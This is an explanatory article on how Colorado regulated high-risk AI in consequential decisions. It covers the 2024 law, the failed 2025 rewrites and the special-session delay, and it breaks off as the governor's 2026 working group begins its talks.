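# How Colorado passed SB 26-189, the 2026 replacement for its 2024 AI law

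## What did Colorado's 2024 AI law require, and why was it reopened at once?

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, or SB 189, regulates software that businesses and public agencies use to help decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 14, 2026. It replaced Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 law), which Polis had signed two years earlier but the state never enforced. The 2024 law was the first in the United States to regulate high-risk AI comprehensively, according to Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* that lawmakers had been trying to revise the 2024 law since Polis signed it.

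### The problem and the definitions

Suppose a Denver company with 300 employees receives 2,000 applications for a supervisor's job and buys software to rank them. The vendor trained the software on records of people other employers had hired and promoted. If those employers mostly promoted men, the software may learn to give lower scores to applicants with traits more common among women, such as a two-year gap in employment, even though it never receives an applicant's sex. Hundreds of women then fall below the cutoff. Nobody at the company intended this, and a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that software scored her.

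Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat who sponsored the bill, told colleagues that AI systems already showed bias in housing, bank loans and job applications (Colorado Politics, *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law*, 2024). Civil-rights law already forbids much of this, but civil-rights experts thought the law lagged far behind the technology, according to Rice and colleagues.

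The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), splits responsibility between developers and deployers, though a single firm can be both. The vendor in the example is a developer, a person doing business in Colorado who develops an AI system or "intentionally and substantially" modifies one. A modification counts if it is deliberate and creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The hiring company is a deployer, a person doing business in the state who uses a high-risk AI system.

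A system is high-risk if it makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions are those with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or terms for, education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in the decision and can alter the outcome. For example, a score that a recruiter reads before choosing whom to interview counts if it could change the choice, even though the recruiter makes the final decision.

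Algorithmic discrimination is any condition in which use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of age, race, sex, disability, religion or another protected trait. The word "impact" brings in what lawyers call disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral hurts one group more than another, as with the ranking software in the example. Rice and colleagues thought the definition covered both disparate impact and intentional discrimination, though they suggested that "unlawful" may have signaled an intent to clarify existing civil-rights law rather than expand it.

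### What each side had to do

Both sides owed consumers "reasonable care" against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The standard was deliberately vague, and Rice and colleagues expected enforcers to weigh a company's circumstances and industry standards, so that a biased result alone would not establish a violation. A company that followed the law's specific requirements gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning the attorney general would have to assume it had taken such care unless evidence showed otherwise.

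Most of the requirements for developers were about providing information. The vendor would have to give the hiring company a description of the software's limitations, foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, a summary of its training data, and an account of how the vendor had tested it for bias. It would also have to explain how a person should monitor the software in use. On its website, the vendor would have to list the kinds of high-risk systems it sold and describe how it managed the risk of discrimination. If its own testing showed that the software had caused discrimination, or probably had, or if a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination, the vendor would have 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer.

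That last duty drew heavy resistance. According to Rice and colleagues, industry groups argued that a developer is badly placed to discover the effects of its customers' use of a product. The brief itself added that it may be hard to tell a system's bias against one person from a pattern that harms a whole group.

Deployers had more to do. The hiring company would need a risk management program, with a written policy and named staff for finding and reducing discrimination. The law measured such programs against recognized standards, mainly the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The company would also have to complete an impact assessment, a written study of the system's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination, and of the steps taken to reduce those risks. It would repeat the study every year and within 90 days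 of any substantial modification, and keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the system. It would need a separate annual review to check that the software was not discriminating. If the company discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have 90 days to notify the attorney general.

Before the decision, the company would have to tell the applicant that it was using the software, for what purpose, and how to contact the company. If it rejected her, it would have to give her the main reasons, including how far the software had contributed, what type of data it had processed, and where that data came from. She could correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. Separately, a business offering any AI system meant to interact with consumers, such as a customer-service chatbot, would have to tell them they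 were dealing with AI unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

The law had many exceptions. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if it did not train the system on its own data and met certain other conditions. It still had to give consumers notices and a way to appeal, and small developers had no similar exemption. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks whose regulators imposed equivalent requirements. Neither developers nor deployers had to reveal trade secrets. The law also exempted systems intended for a "narrow procedural task," as well as calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and similar tools, provided these tools were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

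### Who could enforce it

Only the attorney general could bring a case under the 2024 law, and a violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer-protection statute. Three legal terms recur in the later negotiations:

- A private right of action is the right of an individual, and not only the attorney general, to sue over a violation. The 2024 law expressly ruled one out, although a rejected applicant kept any claim she had under other laws, including civil-rights law.
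- A right to cure is a period in which a business told of a violation may fix it before the attorney general sues. The 2024 law had no such period. It offered a narrower defense to a business that found and fixed its own violation, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. The business had to prove all of this.
- Joint and several liability is a rule that lets an injured person recover the full damages from any one of several responsible parties. The 2024 law did not impose it, but a developer and a deployer would both have reason to care about it, since either could end up paying for the other's mistake.

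### Four weeks in the legislature

A Colorado bill starts in a committee of the chamber where its sponsor introduces it. The committee hears witnesses, may amend the bill, and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Its members debate and amend the bill at second reading and take the final recorded vote at third reading. The other chamber then goes through the same steps. If the second chamber changes the bill, the first must accept the changes and pass the bill again, or the two must negotiate. The governor then signs the bill, vetoes it, or lets it become law unsigned.

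The 2024 bill passed the legislature in four weeks. According to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Rodriguez introduced it on April 10, the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it 3-2 on April 24, and the Senate passed it 23-11 on May 3. A House committee took it up the next day, a Saturday. The House passed an amended version 41-22 on May 8, the last day of the session, and the Senate accepted the changes and repassed the bill 28-7 a few hours before adjournment.

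Events in Connecticut made the schedule harder to follow. Rodriguez had worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, on identical bills that other states or Congress could copy, to prevent a patchwork of state laws. In the *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) from the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' group, sixteen trade and business groups complained that they often had to read Connecticut's amendments to learn what would appear in Colorado a week or two later. Then Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, threatened a veto, and the bill there died. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reported that Rodriguez went ahead with his own bill despite calls, including from the Polis administration, to turn it into a task force instead. That left Colorado as the only state with such a law.

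### A signature "with reservations"

Polis had made money as an internet entrepreneur before he entered politics, and people at the Capitol talked about a possible veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked him to veto the bill. He signed it on May 17, 2024, and attached a letter to lawmakers explaining why he was uneasy about it.

His sharpest objection was that the law ignored intent. He wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent," and he asked the legislature to reexamine that idea before 2026, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). His description of American law was incomplete, because employment law has recognized disparate-impact claims since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in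 1971. Dropping disparate impact would also have excluded cases like the ranking software, where nobody intends harm. Rice and colleagues noted that federal regulators, data scientists and civil-rights advocates considered disparate impact a necessary part of any rule against biased AI.

Polis also warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of state-by-state rules that would slow innovation and deter competition. He preferred a federal law that would replace the states' rules, but if Congress did not pass one, he wanted the legislature to amend the 2024 law to match evidence-based recommendations. He told industry and others to use the time before it took effect to "fine tune the provisions." The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he had already told reporters the 2026 start left ample time for improvements, which was largely why he felt able to sign. Businesses acted on his call for changes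 within days of the signing.

### What businesses objected to

Critics complained most often that the law was too broad. It defined an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Colorado Technology Association, which has more than 300 member companies, wrote to Polis that this could describe all software. The definition is very wide on its own, but nearly all the heavy duties applied only to high-risk systems. The more practical worry was that companies could not easily tell when ordinary software became a substantial factor in a decision about someone, and would bear the consequences if they guessed wrong.

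The association also objected to appeals. In a letter reported by The Colorado Sun, it argued that because rejected applicants cannot know whether an algorithm discriminated against them, people could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse." That is a fair reading of the law, which did not require the person appealing to show any sign of discrimination. A lender handling thousands of rejections would see an open-ended cost, while a consumer advocate would answer that requiring proof first would defeat the purpose of an appeal, since applicants cannot see inside the system.

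Startups had narrower fears. Eli Wood, founder of the software company Black Flag Design, told Colorado Politics that small firms build on open-source AI systems that bigger companies often help create, and that the law could penalize small firms for bias inherited from those systems. Inherited bias would not by itself have violated the law, which imposed a duty of reasonable care. But a firm of Wood's size would still have had to test for such bias and document the results, because the exemption for small deployers did not cover small developers.

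Logan Cerkovnik, who ran a Denver AI startup called Thumper.ai, worried about whether his company would be liable if a bank fed loan applications into its general-purpose language model. The law partly settled this, since a developer's duty of care covered risks arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses." He also asked Colorado Newsline whether the state was moving from punishing actual discrimination to punishing the risk of it. In a sense it was, because a company could violate the law by skipping an impact assessment even if its software treated everyone fairly.

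The sixteen groups behind the AFSA letter included the Colorado Hospital Association as well as payment and advertising companies, so the discontent went well beyond software makers. They argued that the legislature had rushed, that existing employment and discrimination laws already protected Coloradans whatever technology a business used, and that companies would hesitate to invest in Colorado because its law would make it an outlier. There was little evidence for the last claim, since no business had yet complied with the law and the letter gave no estimate of the effect on investment. There was more evidence that the legislature had rushed, as the dates show.

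### The case for the law

Grace Gedye, a Consumer Reports policy analyst who supported the law, said consumers were "totally in the dark" about the software that helped companies choose tenants, students and employees. People who don't know that an algorithm rejected them have no reason to look for a lawyer, so a civil-rights law that depends on their complaints will seldom be used against the algorithm. Supporters meant the notices and explanations to give people this information, and the impact assessments to make companies look for bias before anyone complained.

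In the slides *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, a coalition of 13 labor, civil-rights and consumer groups, including the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado AFL-CIO, praised the law's direct notices, its impact assessments, and its broad definition of covered systems, which made the law harder to evade. Businesses drew the opposite conclusion from the same definition, which suggests how hard a compromise would be.

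Few advocates thought the law was strong. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that its enforcement was very weak, its small-business exemption was much too broad, and its trade-secret exemption left an opening for "mischief." He said the law originated in model legislation by a maker of human-resources software and was about as good as he could hope for given that origin. Workday, a company that sells such software, welcomed the law but said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states, not in Colorado.

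Consumer Reports objected that "narrow procedural task" was undefined and that a company might claim the exemption for screening résumés, which is close to what the law was meant to regulate. Deployers could also choose their own methods for measuring bias. This spared them unsuitable audit rules, but according to civil-society critics cited in the brief by Rice and colleagues, it also let them declare their own systems fair. Both camps wanted the legislature to reopen the law, but they wanted opposite changes.

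### The June 2024 letter

Industry moved first. About 200 technology executives and venture capitalists complained to state officials in early June, The Colorado Sun reported that month, and talks about changing the law began. On June 13, less than four weeks after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez published an open letter promising to revise it. They conceded that a broad definition combined with proactive disclosure could impose prohibitive costs on local businesses, and they named five areas for change, which Colorado Politics set out:

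- narrowing the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones;
- regulating developers rather than the smaller companies that use AI inside other firms' software;
- moving from proactive disclosure to ordinary enforcement, with the attorney general investigating after the fact;
- "making clear" that the right of appeal meant taking a matter to the attorney general, and that people could also go to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission;
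- considering other ways to make the state welcoming to new technology while preventing discrimination.

Together these changes would have rewritten much of the law. The enacted text let a rejected applicant appeal to the deployer, with human review, so the change to appeals was more than a clarification. A complaint to the attorney general might lead to an investigation, but it would not get her application reviewed again. Ending proactive disclosure could have removed the website statements and the 90-day reports, and possibly the notices to consumers; the letter did not specify which. Its signers left the details to talks over the following months, alongside a task force the legislature had created in a companion bill.

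Rodriguez's signature was the surprising one, because nine days earlier he and his House cosponsors had issued a press release, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), in which he presented the law as an example to the country. Weiser said in the same release that the law "sets a new standard for AI governance." That spring, Weiser's office had testified that the bill might contain too few guardrails, according to The Sum & Substance.

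Weiser later explained his change of position in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025). He told senators that the 2024 bill had moved too quickly and that the three officials wrote their letter because the risk of unintended consequences was significant. By the time he testified, he thought that perhaps deployers should only have to disclose their use of AI, while developers did the impact assessments. He added that enforcing the law against so many kinds of deployer would be a "massive" challenge for his department.

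Some in the industry wanted the law repealed rather than revised. Doug Johnson of the Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, responded to the June letter by offering to work with policymakers on a repeal.

### Three start dates

The legislature had adjourned in May 2024, so it could not amend the law before January 2025 without a special session. The governor usually calls these extra sessions and chooses their subjects. The law's duties were to begin on February 1, 2026. Attempts to rewrite them failed in 2025, and at a special session that August lawmakers settled for delaying them until June 30, 2026. Polis signed the delay on August 28, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

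The third date, January 1, 2027, first appeared in a draft released in March 2026 by a working group that Polis had appointed. The employment lawyers Argento and Gordon described the draft in *Colorado’s Artificial Intelligence Law Could Be on the Chopping Block*. SB 189 kept the January 1 date, with a narrower set of duties taking effect then.

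## Why did the 2025 attempts to rewrite the law fail?

A split among Democrats blocked a rewrite of the 2024 law in 2025. The party held large majorities in both chambers of the Colorado legislature, so Republicans could not have blocked one. Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone of Arvada, who had sponsored the law, worked with consumer, labor and civil-rights groups. Polis, Weiser and some moderate Democratic legislators were closer to the technology companies. Rodriguez, as majority leader, ran the Senate's calendar, and Polis could veto any bill that reached him. Because each side could stop the other, a rewrite needed near-consensus.

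### The 2024 task force

The legislature had first given the problem to the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force (the 2024 task force), which had 26 members. Rodriguez chaired it, Titone was vice chair, and the members included two Republicans, Senator Mark Baisley and Representative Ron Weinberg. Its business members included Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association. Its consumer and labor members included Gedye of Consumer Reports, Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO. The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025 and heard from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, smaller technology firms, the American Civil Liberties Union and several state agencies.

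Technology and business groups presented their requests together on December 20, 2024. The details are in the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), a clause-by-clause markup of the law. Champoux (2024), in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, summarized the main points for the task force on the groups' behalf. They wanted the legislature to:

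- define algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, in place of "unlawful differential treatment or impact," a phrase they considered potentially vague;
- make developers responsible only for known risks of discrimination and no longer for reasonably foreseeable ones;
- treat any company that met the law's specific requirements as having taken reasonable care, with no chance for the attorney general to show otherwise;
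- drop the 90-day reports of discrimination, and let the attorney general demand a company's documents only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation;
- add a right to cure;
- replace the consumer's appeal to the deployer with a chance to report concerns to the attorney general;
- move the start date to 2027.

Several of these requests followed the June 2024 letter closely, but the change to "known" risks went further. The groups argued that the law expected developers to predict how customers would use their products, but its duty of care already covered only "intended and contracted uses." Under the 2024 law, the vendor of the ranking software would have had to guard against a bias it should have foreseen, such as low scores for women with gaps in employment. Under the industry text, a vendor that never tested for the bias might not have known of it, and so might have had no duty to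 prevent it.

Disclosure also divided the task force at its last hearing. According to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing*, public-interest groups denied that the disclosure rules would reveal trade secrets to competitors. The groups said the rules required limited transparency, meant to show whether a company was obeying the law.

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (February 2025) sorted the proposed changes into four groups by how close the parties were to agreement. The members appeared to agree only on "a handful of relatively minor proposed changes," which the report did not list. They accepted that some other concerns were valid, including those about the definition of a consequential decision and the timing of impact assessments, but had not settled the details.

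A harder set of changes depended on one another. For example, public-interest groups might accept fewer reports to the attorney general if consumers received better explanations directly. Whether they would accept a narrower definition of algorithmic discrimination depended on what duty companies would have to prevent it.

On the remaining issues the report found "firm disagreement" and made no substantive recommendation:

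- the meaning of "substantial factor," which determined how much software the law covered;
- the duty of care, and whether to have one at all;
- the exemption for small businesses;
- a right to cure;
- trade secrets;
- the right to appeal;
- the attorney general's power to make rules, and possibly the start date.

The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group* (2025) fairly described the result as more disagreement than agreement. The task force's report listed fifteen issues in the last three groups, and the members had not agreed on a fix for any of them. These included much of what industry wanted most. The task force could only recommend more talks, and Rodriguez assured its members that the legislature would eventually amend the law.

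### SB 25-318

Rodriguez introduced his amending bill on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended, with Titone as the House sponsor. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have given industry much of what it had requested. It would have repealed developers' and deployers' duty of reasonable care and the 90-day reports to the attorney general, and tied algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing law. Most remaining duties, and all enforcement, would have started on January 1, 2027.

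The bill also widened the exemptions. It would have raised the size limit for deployers exempt from some of the law's requirements from 50 employees to 500, then lowered it to 250 in April 2028 and 100 a year later. Developers of general-purpose systems would have been exempt from most duties if they did not promote the systems for consequential decisions, or if their contracts prohibited such uses. That would have eased Logan Cerkovnik's worry about how a bank might use his company's language model.

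Employers received a separate exemption for software used only to recruit outside candidates. It covered employers of any size until the end of March 2027, those with fewer than 500 employees for the next two years, and eventually only those with fewer than 15. The Denver company with 300 employees could have ranked outside applicants until April 2029 without giving them the notices or explanations the law required. It would still have had to use the software as the vendor intended and let applicants see any impact assessment the vendor had done.

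Even without this exemption, a rejected applicant would usually have lost her right to appeal. The bill excluded "competitive" decisions from appeal, such as a choice among candidates for a job with no openings left. It allowed appeals of other decisions only if the result was based on incorrect personal data or on unlawful information or inferences. The bill would have required risk programs, impact assessments, corrections and appeals only when a company used the software's output "without meaningful human involvement." These requirements would not have applied if a recruiter seriously considered the scores and had authority to overrule them.

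Companies nevertheless had reasons to oppose the bill. It required much more detailed notices than the 2024 law did. Before a decision, a deployer would have had to name the software and its developer, list the personal traits that the software evaluated, describe the method and explain why those traits were relevant. A deployer that could not make these disclosures accurately could not have used the system. The disclosure requirements would have taken effect on May 1, 2026, eight months before the rest of the bill. The bill's official summary also lists no right to cure, which would let companies fix violations before facing enforcement. Technology companies were already calling the 2024 law a disclosure law rather than a consumer-protection law, The Colorado Sun reported, and the bill would have required more disclosure.

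### The hearing on May 5

The Senate Committee on Business, Labor, & Technology heard the bill on May 5. Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, offered a replacement for the bill's entire text. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025), no witness supported the bill. Saunders and three other witnesses for the Colorado Technology Association opposed it, as did the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association wanted amendments. Forseth, for the AFL-CIO, was neutral, although labor had defended the 2024 law.

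Weiser submitted written testimony calling the bill as introduced "inadequate." He recommended a one-year delay if lawmakers could not fix it before adjournment. He argued in part that more and more ordinary software contained AI, which made it hard to regulate users of AI without also regulating users of ordinary software. Weiser also wanted to exempt startups from impact assessments if they had raised no more than $10 million, earned no more than $5 million and existed for no more than five years. The bill used nearly the same financial tests to excuse small developers from some disclosures, but added a cap on the number of consequential decisions their products could be used to make. Weiser and Rodriguez were fairly close on startups but much further apart on whether deployers should have to do impact assessments.

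The committee rejected an amendment from Baisley, 3-4. Rodriguez then moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely, which kills a bill in Colorado, and the committee agreed, 5-2. The hearing took less than an hour. Rodriguez had concluded that nine months of talks could not produce consensus, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*.

The committee killed the bill on May 5, two days before adjournment, according to the official history, the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). Some later accounts differ. The Gazette reported that the bill died on the last day of the session, and Kiowa County Press (2025) wrote that it "died on the calendar." The confusion may come from the attempt to delay the 2024 law, which lasted until the night of May 6.

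### The letter and the midnight deadline

Late that Monday afternoon, Polis, Weiser, the mayor of Denver and Democratic members of Congress, including Senator Michael Bennet, published a letter asking state legislators to delay the law until January 2027 so that business and consumer advocates could work out a "balanced, future-ready framework." SB 25-318 would have moved most of the law's duties to that date, but it had already failed, so supporters of a delay needed another bill.

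They chose SB 25-322, a technical bill about the attorney general's office and discovery requests. At about 10:30 p.m. on May 6, Representative William Lindstedt, a Broomfield Democrat, moved to change the bill's title and add the delay, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). Colorado Politics (2025) credited the amendment to the bill's House sponsor, Shannon Bird, who supported it, but the official text, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2025), carries Lindstedt's name.

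Colorado requires second and third reading on different days, so the House had to finish second reading before midnight on Tuesday to pass the bill on Wednesday, the last day of the session. Titone could block it by talking past midnight. She argued that negotiators could work through the summer and autumn and have a bill ready by January, a month before the law took effect. One delay would lead to others, she said, and large technology companies would go on operating without substantial oversight. The House majority leader got permission to limit debate to an hour, but Titone's filibuster killed SB 25-322 that night, Government Technology reported, and the law kept its February 2026 start date.

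Titone's tactic made sense for someone who preferred the 2024 law to no law. As long as the law was due to take effect in February, companies needed a deal more than consumer groups did, and a delay to 2027 would have removed most of the pressure on them. The tactic was risky because the legislature would not meet again until January 14, which left less than three weeks to pass a replacement.

### Four bills in a special session

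On August 6, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million caused by federal tax changes, and he put the AI law on the agenda. Rodriguez objected to the timing, telling The Colorado Sun that he had been ready to work on the law all summer so that the legislature could deal with it as soon as the 2026 session began in January. The special session opened on August 21, and MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado’s AI Law* reported four competing bills.

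| Bill | Sponsors | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| SB 25B-004 | Sen. Rodriguez; Reps. Titone and Jennifer Bacon (Democrats) | Replace the 2024 law with disclosures, a right to correct data, and shared liability for developers and deployers |
| HB 25B-1008 | Reps. Lindstedt and Michael Carter and Sen. Judy Amabile (Democrats); Sen. Lisa Frizell (Republican) | Replace it with lighter disclosures under existing consumer-protection law, starting in January 2027 |
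| HB 25B-1009 | Rep. Weinberg (Republican) | Delay the law and limit it to decisions about employment or public safety |
| SB 25B-008 | Sen. Baisley (Republican) | Repeal the law and state that AI developers must follow anti-discrimination law |

The Republican bills had little chance in a Democratic legislature, and a House committee killed Weinberg's on the first day. The two bills with Democratic sponsors were more alike than the rhetoric suggested. Neither created a private right of action, and both dropped the developers' risk assessments and the appeals to deployers, the parts of the 2024 law that companies had attacked most.

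Rodriguez's bill, SB 25B-004, had the short title "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act." The draft (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026*, 2025) would have required a deployer to tell people before a decision that it would use an algorithmic system, and to name the system and its developer. Within 30 days of using it, the deployer would have had to list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the system's output, or all of them if there were fewer. People could then have seen and corrected the data. The draft also covered more than the 2024 law's definition of AI did, because it applied to any process that used statistical modeling or data analytics to produce a simplified output such as a score.

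The list of 20 characteristics became the first big dispute. Titone said it let people see what had gone into a decision without exposing the proprietary algorithm. Companies replied that deployers couldn't access this information, and Saunders called the requirement "technically infeasible," according to The Sum & Substance's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025). Her objection didn't hold for all software, since American lenders already have to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and a conventional credit model can supply them. The objection was stronger for a general-purpose language model reading a résumé, because nobody can reliably rank the characteristics that mattered.

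Lindstedt's bill, HB 25B-1008, would have required less of companies. It used the federal definition of AI and relied mainly on the attorney general for enforcement. Two officials from the Polis administration told a House committee that it struck "the right balance." Labor and consumer advocates thought it protected almost nobody; the AFL-CIO called it "a mirage of consumer protection." Nina DiSalvo, policy director of the law firm Towards Justice, argued that the bill's wording would also block lawsuits people could already bring when an AI system broke civil-rights or consumer law. Lindstedt amended the bill to say that people could still bring those lawsuits.

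Both bills cleared their first committees on August 21, Rodriguez's by 4-3 and Lindstedt's by 8-5. The hearing on SB 25B-004 was very different from the one in May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 26 witnesses in support, among them AARP, the ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports and the AFL-CIO. Another 14 wanted amendments, three opposed the bill and two were neutral. Rodriguez had gained consumer and labor support by writing a simpler bill built around individual rights, but most business witnesses still wanted changes. Two administration officials also wanted changes, which made a veto possible.

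To reduce the opposition, Rodriguez exempted public agencies, including school districts, from the disclosure requirements and clarified that the list of 20 characteristics applied only to consequential decisions. On August 22, Lindstedt's side cut HB 25B-1008 down to a delay of the law until October 2026, which left Rodriguez's bill as the only serious rewrite. Lindstedt said the legislature should handle the subject in a regular session, when it had time for a proper discussion, Kiowa County Press reported.

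### A deal that lasted overnight

By the evening of Sunday, August 24, leading Democrats were telling colleagues that they had the framework of an agreement. Consumer advocates and part of the technology industry had accepted it, according to The Colorado Sun. Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* reported that the framework would have simplified the disclosures further, kept the right to correct personal data and changed how developers and deployers shared liability.

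The proposal began to lose support by Monday morning. "It only took a few more hours to undo that work," Rodriguez said, as quoted in *Colorado Special Session Sends First Set of Bills to Governor* (Wilson, 2025). He told the Senate that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together, but that "big tech" had refused because of the liability terms. Titone said the technology companies wanted unreasonable influence over the drafting. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said only that the proposal "fell short" and called for clearer, more practical rules.

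Rodriguez's account leaves out some of the opposition. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) reports that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, whose concerns extend beyond technology, also called the liability provision "harmful." Some businesses may have joined the deal, but the chamber had not accepted its central term.

### What joint and several liability would have meant

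Before the session opened, Axios' *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session* (2025) identified liability as one of the hardest questions. In an ordinary Colorado injury case, each defendant pays damages only in proportion to its fault. SB 25B-004 instead made the developer and deployer of an algorithmic system jointly and severally liable for any "violation of law facilitated by the deployer's use" of the system, so an injured person could collect the full amount from either.

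Suppose the applicant in the earlier example sues under existing anti-discrimination law and wins $100,000. The court finds the hiring company 80 percent at fault, because it ignored signs of bias, and the software vendor 20 percent at fault. If each pays its own share, the company owes $80,000 and the vendor $20,000. If the company has gone bankrupt, the applicant receives only the vendor's $20,000.

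Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $100,000 from the vendor. The vendor could then try to recover $80,000 from the company, but if the company were bankrupt, the vendor would end up paying five times its share. The rule could also hurt a deployer. If the vendor were a failed startup that was 80 percent at fault, the hiring company could have to pay all $100,000, even though its own share was $20,000.

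The bill would have given the applicant a second defendant, who might have more money, but not a new right to sue, since she would still have needed to prove a violation of some other law. The draft also went further than the example by not requiring any finding that the developer was at fault. A developer could have been liable for everything if a customer broke the law while using its software as intended.

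The draft let developers escape joint liability only for misuse of their software. Suppose the hiring company used applicant-ranking software to choose which employees to lay off. The developer would have to prove that this was misuse, that the misuse caused the violation, and that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. It would also have to show either that its disclosures had specifically prohibited the misuse, or that it had neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen it.

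Reports differ on what the Sunday deal changed. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* described a late amendment that would have created joint and several liability and removed "safe-harbor language" from the original bill. The draft included joint liability from the start, so losing the safe harbor probably alarmed developers most. If that language was the misuse exception, the vendor in the layoff example would have had to pay for a use it had forbidden.

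Supporters had a good argument for making developers share the cost. A rejected applicant deals only with the employer and cannot tell whether bias came from the vendor's training data or the employer's settings. Under joint liability, she would not lose compensation because she could not identify the source or because one firm had no money. Developers would also have a strong reason to test their products, which they can usually do better than a school or a small landlord. Rodriguez said Colorado could be the first state with AI rules that made companies liable when their systems caused harm.

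Developers objected that they never deal with the applicant and cannot supervise every customer. A vendor could require customers to cover its losses, but that promise is worthless if the customer cannot pay. Technology leaders predicted that companies would move AI development to other states. Whether or not that happened, the added financial risk was clear, and a large developer would face it with each of its many customers. Dividing damages by fault, as SB 189 later did, would have limited that risk but left some injured people without full compensation.

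### SB 25B-004 becomes a delay

After several more hours of talks on Monday, Rodriguez gave up on the rewrite. The special session could not end until the legislature dealt with the AI law, so he replaced the contents of SB 25B-004 with a new start date for the law, June 30, 2026. Saunders and Furman welcomed the extra time. Carter, who had sponsored the rival bill with Lindstedt, said a delay was the only option. Progressive House Democrats complained that technology companies had used their money and influence to defeat the rewrite and gain time to weaken the 2024 law. Titone took her name off the bill that night and said she would not support "kicking the can down the road."

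The House first voted to move the date to October 1, 2026, then accepted June 30 and passed the bill 48-14, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). The Senate gave final approval on August 26 by a vote of 29-3, with three members excused. HB 25B-1008 died in the House the same day.

The signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), kept the title "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems" but added no transparency requirements. It changed February 1 to June 30 throughout the 2024 law and left the duties as they were, including impact assessments and appeals. Violations could still bring fines of up to $20,000 each. The sponsors included Lindstedt, Carter, Frizell and Baisley, who had all backed competing bills. Because the new date fell after the 2026 regular session, the legislature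 had a full 120 days to try again before companies had to comply.

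## How did the governor's working group reach agreement?

The Colorado AI Policy Work Group negotiated in private for five months and published a draft law on March 17, 2026. Consumer groups gave up the parts of the 2024 law that businesses disliked most. Businesses accepted notices to consumers, a qualified right to human review, and a clause saying developers could be liable for discrimination. Every voting member backed the draft, though nearly all wanted changes.

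### Who was in the room

Polis convened the group by letter on October 13, 2025, seven weeks after the special session ended with a delay to the 2024 law. He asked for "evidence-based policy solutions" that would reduce bias, avoid ambiguity, help the economy grow and match national standards, The Gazette reported. Members were to study other states' laws, including California's, and to consider enforcement together with the duties being enforced. Polis wrote that "Colorado should not go it alone" and still hoped that Congress would act.

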